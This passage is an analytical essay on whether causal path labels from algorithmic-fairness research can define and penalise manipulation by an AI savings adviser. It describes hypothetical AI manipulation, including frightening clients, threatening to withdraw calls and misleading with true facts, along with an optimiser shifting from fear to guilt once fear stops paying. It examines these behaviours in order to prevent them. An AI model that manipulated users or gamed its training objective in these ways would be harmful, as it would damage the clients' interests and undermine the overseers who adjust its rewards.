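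For the savings adviser, a summary might read: "You will come to think that the plan is cheap and that you should join." A client who wrongly believes that the plan is expensive might reject this as a sales pitch and never learn from the fees that she is wrong. She would be deciding which evidence to hear using beliefs that may themselves need correcting. It might be better for someone else to read the summary for her, but the firm would have to find a person with sound beliefs about the plan and no stake in the sale.

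The summary also has to be accurate. It would describe the *intended* change, but an argument can also have unintended effects. Shen and colleagues found that AI models were only moderately good at predicting how people's beliefs actually changed. If the firm rewarded the summariser for sign-ups, the summariser would have an incentive to make every change sound welcome.

Even an accurate summary of the intended change can leave out the method. An honest account of the fees and a horror story about poverty could both lead the client to believe that she should join. The summary could add that the adviser plans to frighten her, but then she would be taking the disclosure test before hearing the horror story, and the warning could protect her from it. Telling her in the summary that the adviser would stop her weekly calls unless she joined would itself deliver the threat.

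## Whether a labelled graph can settle the moral question

Researchers who study discrimination by algorithms label causal paths as fair or unfair to work out whether a decision treats people unfairly because of their sex or race. They were doing this several years before Farquhar and colleagues applied a similar idea to manipulation.

### Fair and unfair paths to a university place

In the autumn of 1973, 12,763 people applied for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44.2 per cent of the 8,442 men and 34.6 per cent of the 4,321 women, according to Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*. Peter Bickel and co-authors examined the departments separately in 1975 and found no significant difference between the sexes. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. A graph of the case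 has two paths:

sex → choice of department → admission

sex → admission

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call the choice of department a "resolving variable", meaning that sex influences it "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". On that labelling, only the direct path counts as discrimination.

Measuring the direct path takes a nested counterfactual: how many women would have got in if they had kept their choice of department but the departments had treated them as men? If no hidden factor affects both the choice of department and admission, the effect of being a woman along the direct path is

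$$\sum_d \big[P(\text{admitted}\mid d,\text{woman})-P(\text{admitted}\mid d,\text{man})\big]\,P(d\mid\text{woman}),$$

where $d$ runs over the departments. The table gives the figures for the six largest.

| Department | Women who applied | Women admitted (%) | Men admitted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 82 | 62 |
| B | 25 | 68 | 60 |
| C | 593 | 34 | 37 |
| D | 375 | 35 | 33 |
| E | 393 | 24 | 28 |
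| F | 341 | 7 | 6 |

Together these departments admitted about 30 per cent of the women and 44 per cent of the men. If each department had admitted women at its rate for men, they would still have admitted about 30 per cent of the women overall. The direct effect is therefore almost zero, and the whole gap runs through the choice of department. But the formula gives an average, and Bhadane and colleagues point out that it can be zero when some departments favour men and others favour women. Women's admission rate was 20 percentage points higher than men's in department A and 4 points lower in department E.

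The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel's analysis because a hidden factor might affect both where people applied and whether they got in. If the women who applied to a department were better qualified than the men, for example, equal admission rates could conceal discrimination. Bhadane and colleagues have devised statistical tests that allow for such a factor.

The same labels can guide a system that makes decisions. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) sets a person's sex to a baseline value along the unfair paths only. Suppose bias in an employer's test lowers women's scores by 5 points, and a woman scores 60. The method predicts as if she had scored 65 and keeps the other information in her score. Similarly, a path-specific objective scores the savings adviser as if the client were calm.

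### Where the fairness labels come from

Chiappa and Gillam say the effect of sex through choice of department "is not unfair". *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) accepts that path if we interpret the choice as under the applicant's control, and *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) similarly assumes free will. Bickel and his co-authors, however, attribute the disparity to biases in society. If schools had steered girls away from some subjects, many people would call the path through department choice unfair, but the arrows and the numbers in the table would be the same.

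Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, accept that the label doesn't come from the graph. They call the choice of unfair paths a "domain specific issue". Their example is a fitness test that affects men's and women's chances of getting a job differently. The path from sex through the test to the hiring decision may be fair for a construction job but unfair for an accounting job. They judge any formal definition of fairness by whether it fits human intuitions about examples.

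Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, think the problem starts when someone draws the graph, before anyone labels its paths. Causal graphs assume modularity, which means that any one causal mechanism could be changed without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it is to have a particular sex in our society. If being a woman in 1973 partly meant facing certain expectations about what to study, we can't change an applicant's sex while holding those expectations fixed and still be talking about sex as a social status. They propose diagrams of what makes up a social category, which they consider a better starting point for arguing about which practices are discriminatory.

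Only part of this objection applies to the savings adviser. A designer can easily change what the adviser says, whereas nobody can run an experiment that changes an applicant's sex. But the objection does apply to some of the client's states of mind. If fear of poverty partly consists in believing that one may become poor, the belief is part of the fear rather than a cause of it, and the designer can't hold the fear at "calm" while the belief changes.

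One defence of the labels is that they at least put the moral judgement where others can see it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves credit causal models with making researchers state what they think causes what, and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that researchers must state where one social category ends and another begins. Kilbertus and colleagues want people to spend less time looking for a single statistical test of fairness and more time arguing about such assumptions. I find this a persuasive case for drawing the graph, since a critic who thinks schools steered the women can point at one arrow and say so. But on this defence, the graph records a moral judgement that somebody made on other grounds.

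### Two acts on one path

A label applies to a type of path, but manipulation is something one person does to another on a particular occasion. Two acts can therefore have the same graph, with all the same numbers, and still differ morally.

Maria and Ruth are clients of the savings firm with the same pension, the same temperament and the same habit of putting things off. Maria has asked the adviser to frighten her into saving, because nothing else gets her to act. Ruth has asked it to compare two plans. The adviser warns each of them that it is about to exaggerate in order to frighten her, and then sends both the same story about a destitute pensioner. The story frightens them equally, and each woman's chance of joining rises from 0.1 to 0.4:

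the story → fear → joining

Ruth has a complaint that Maria doesn't have, because Maria asked the adviser to do this. Labelling the path gives the adviser the same credit in both cases. The disclosure test doesn't distinguish the cases either, since both women know what the adviser is doing.

Roles can make the same kind of difference. A poker player can bluff an opponent into folding, and an adviser can invent a deadline to get a client to sign. In both cases a false signal creates a false belief, which leads to a choice, but the poker players have agreed to a game that includes bluffing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that trickery in games, like playing on an audience's emotions in a drama, may not be wrong. It also describes Patricia Greenspan's view that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. Those terms vary between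 relationships, and a graph of how a message affects a client's mind doesn't include them.

Labels can still track some differences between acts. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. An accidental bump could have had the same effect by the same route. If Jones got no credit for his rival's absence, he would have no reason to push him, though he might still bump him by accident. A path-specific objective similarly removes the reason to use a path deliberately, but doesn't rule out accidental effects through it. This doesn't help distinguish Maria's case from Ruth's, because the adviser uses fear on purpose with both.

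### Adding the missing variable

The obvious response is that the graph of Maria and Ruth is incomplete. If the designer adds a variable for whether the client asked to be frightened, the two cases no longer look alike.

In this example, though, the new variable has no effect on what happens to the client. The two women are equally frightened and equally likely to join, so no arrow runs from the request to the fear or to the choice. Maria's request does affect whether the adviser wrongs her, but a causal graph shows only what affects events. The designer can draw an arrow from the request to the adviser's score, but she would be drawing it because she already thinks consent matters.

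The designer also has to say what counts as a request. If a ticked box is enough, the adviser could nag Ruth until she ticked it. The designer could require informed and free consent, but many philosophers think that manipulated consent isn't valid. To know whether Ruth's consent is valid, the designer may first have to know whether the adviser manipulated her into giving it, which is what the new variable was supposed to determine.

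Other missing variables lead to the same choice. The table lists some conditions for approving an influence, all of which a designer could check without making a moral judgement. For each condition, it gives a case that the condition gets wrong and a natural repair.

| Approve the influence if | A case this gets wrong | Repaired condition |
|---|---|---|
| The client ticked a consent box | The adviser nagged her until she did | She consented freely |
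| The adviser said nothing false | It left out a fee | It told her everything she was owed |
| Refusing cost her nothing she already had | Her free trial ended on schedule when she refused | Refusing cost her nothing she was entitled to |
| She was calm when she signed | She was rightly alarmed about her pension | She was no more alarmed than she should have been |

Anyone who wants labels to settle the moral question faces a dilemma. If the labels are purely descriptive, they will miss some manipulation or wrongly count some innocent influence as manipulation. For example, labelling all influence through fear as manipulation would include a true shout of "Fire!". Classifying every case correctly requires labels that use words such as "freely", "owed" and "should", which already contain a moral judgement.

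The dilemma is less damaging than it looks, for two reasons. First, some philosophers would choose the descriptive side. Allen Wood argues against moralised definitions, such as defining murder as wrongful homicide. He thinks we argue better about morality when words like "manipulation" refer to objective facts that give us reasons to condemn something. A designer who agreed with him would label the path through fear as a path through fear, then argue about when using it is wrong. She would have to accept that the label would not always match the moral verdict.

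The other side of the dilemma is also tolerable when someone has already settled elsewhere what the label's moral word requires. The firm's contract may set out what a client is entitled to, and financial regulations may set out what an adviser must tell her. A label that refers to those documents isn't circular, because the moral or legal judgement it relies on isn't a judgement about manipulation. The label "no more alarmed than she should have been" can't avoid circularity this way, because no such document sets the right level of alarm.

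A firm might also try to avoid both sides by training a model on people's verdicts about thousands of conversations. The model could learn distinctions that nobody has managed to write down. But the verdicts would then determine which influence counts as manipulation, and the graph would only show where to apply them. The verdicts may also be as inconsistent as people's ratings of the shopping assistant's misleading replies.

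### Labels that hold only in stated conditions

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) says that the influence of a trait such as race along certain paths may be legitimate "in some circumstances". In Nabi and Shpitser's example of a fitness test, whether the path is fair depends on the job. A designer could write such circumstances into the label. For example, the savings firm might approve the path through fear only if the client has requested frightening messages, using a form the adviser doesn't control, and can withdraw the request at any time.

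Let $w$ be 1 when those conditions hold and 0 when they don't. The objective then counts the client's alarm as

$$E^{*}=wE+(1-w)E_{\bar a},$$

where $E$ is her real alarm and $E_{\bar a}$ is what it would have been if the adviser had kept quiet. Frightening Maria scores 0.4, and frightening Ruth scores 0.1, the same as silence. The label now separates two acts that follow the same path.

However, the condition gives the adviser an incentive to get Ruth to fill in the form, because doing so raises the story's score from 0.1 to 0.4. The designer therefore has to protect the client's request like any other delicate variable, for instance by fixing $w$ before the conversation starts.

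Conditional labels suit a system with one narrow job. Clients come to a savings adviser for only a few things, so a firm could write down most of the conditions that matter. A general-purpose chatbot may play poker with a user, write her a horror story, comfort her and recommend a pension in one afternoon. Which influence is legitimate changes with each activity, and she may not tell the chatbot when she has stopped playing.

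Even in a narrow job, some exceptions will be missing from the list. Suppose Maria's husband dies the day before the frightening story is due. She hasn't withdrawn her request, so every stated condition still holds, but a decent human adviser wouldn't send the story. The firm could add conditions about bereavement, illness and job loss, but it would be adding them because it could already see that sending the story in those cases was wrong.

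### If manipulation has no definition

Some philosophers doubt that manipulation can be defined at all, so the exceptions may never run out. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word has "combinatorial vagueness". It is connected with deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses and several other features, but none of these features is necessary or sufficient for an influence to be manipulative.

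In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen develops this into a theory in which manipulation is a cluster concept. An influence counts as more or less manipulative according to how closely it resembles the clearest examples, and there is no sharp boundary. For Cohen, seeing an influence as manipulation means finding it apt to describe the person as a mechanism that someone is operating. How apt the description is depends on such things as:

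- whether the influencer intends to treat the person in that way
- whether the influence works by "getting into the target's head"
- whether it exploits her psychological vulnerabilities
- how transparent it is
- whether it has effects that she doesn't want
- how far it departs from what people expect in that situation.

The second and third of these describe a path through the person, which a designer could try to label. The others concern the influencer, the results or the setting, so a designer who accepted Cohen's account would have to judge the whole act as well as its path.

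If manipulation comes in degrees, it seems natural to give partial credit. The designer could let $w$ take values between 0 and 1, with a low value for a path that is usually manipulative. But a system that maximises its score doesn't respond to partial credit in the way she would hope. With silence as the default, stating the facts scores 0.5 and adding the alarming speech raises the score to

$$0.5+0.4w.$$

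This is more than 0.5 whenever $w$ is above zero. So an adviser that gets only a tenth of the usual credit for frightening people will still frighten every client it can if the speech carries no penalty. Partial credit changes its behaviour only when something else counts against the speech. With a penalty of 0.1, the adviser would use the speech only when $w$ was above 0.25. The designer has still set a sharp cutoff, which depends on whatever penalty she chose.

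Cohen also denies that manipulation is even typically bad. He thinks that calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means to smooth a conversation is manipulation, and that human relations depend on such things. If he is right, a designer could correctly identify every manipulative path and still not know which ones to disapprove of.

Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right, not because it is manipulation, and that we can see this without defining manipulation. On this view, the designer can ask what the client has a right to instead of whether the path through fear is manipulative. She might have a right, for example, to see the fees or to keep a service the firm promised her.

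Gibert's view explains Maria and Ruth rather well. If there is a right not to be frightened on purpose during a sale, Maria has waived it and Ruth hasn't. Rights also suit binary labels, because people usually think of a right as something one either has or lacks. But a right belongs to a person in a particular relationship, and one act can infringe it by many routes. An adviser that hides a fee wrongs the client whether it distracts her, puts the figure in small print or leaves it out. The firm would do better to write down what the adviser must and must not do than to label the paths in the client's mind.

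According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of this view have to show that every clearly wrongful case of manipulation infringes some right, and they need independent reasons to believe in those rights. I am not sure they can do both for a guilt trip that contains no lies or threats. We could say that people have a right not to have others use their guilt to influence them, but that looks like a right invented to fit the case, and a father would also violate it by shaming his daughter into returning money she embezzled.

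### Rules that don't need a definition

A designer may not need to settle any of this before she labels anything. Barnhill argued in 2022 that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the specific feature that made people call an influence manipulative, and then asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. In a 2025 book, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but he still proposes a legal right against manipulation. He holds that an approximate definition will do if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. He applies the right to several areas, including artificial intelligence and "sludge", which means deliberately making it harder for people to choose something.

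A label on fear during a sale fits this approach. To use it, the savings firm needs only to think that a system should not profit from frightening customers and that the label will do more good than harm, even if some frightening influence is not manipulative.

That second claim depends on how often the label is wrong and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the label stopped every frightening message, including honest warnings, and that wrongly frightening a client does ten times as much harm as withholding an honest warning from her. The label would then be worth having if more than one in eleven frightening messages would have been wrongful. A study of human advisers might find a lower share. But an adviser trained to get signatures would look for whatever frightens people most, so its share would probably be higher. Removing the reward for fear removes its reason to look for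 such messages, which helps most where that search would have done the most harm.

A cautious designer could go further by changing the default for paths she hasn't thought about. Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish two default attitudes to the influence of sex on a decision. On the sceptical view, every path is a problem unless a resolving variable justifies it. On the benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it runs through a variable someone has marked as worrying, such as a person's name. Farquhar and colleagues take something like the benevolent view of influence, since their agent gets credit for everything except what it achieves through variables declared delicate.

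Under a sceptical default, an adviser would earn no reward for threatening to stop a lonely client's weekly calls, even if nobody had foreseen that tactic, because nobody had approved that path. It would also earn no reward for useful services that nobody had foreseen, which I think is a reasonable trade-off for a system that sells pensions. The default still wouldn't prevent an adviser from misleading people with true facts, because that influence runs along the path the designer is most likely to approve.

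I worry about relying on approximate rules because a training objective doesn't apply them as a court would. If a firm finds a way around the wording of a law, a judge can often decide that the new tactic is close enough to the old one for the law to cover it. But if an adviser is no longer rewarded for using fear, it is still fully rewarded for using guilt until someone changes the label, and training will push it towards guilt if guilt works. An approximate label therefore needs people who keep checking what the adviser has learned to do, hear complaints from clients and have the authority to change the label.
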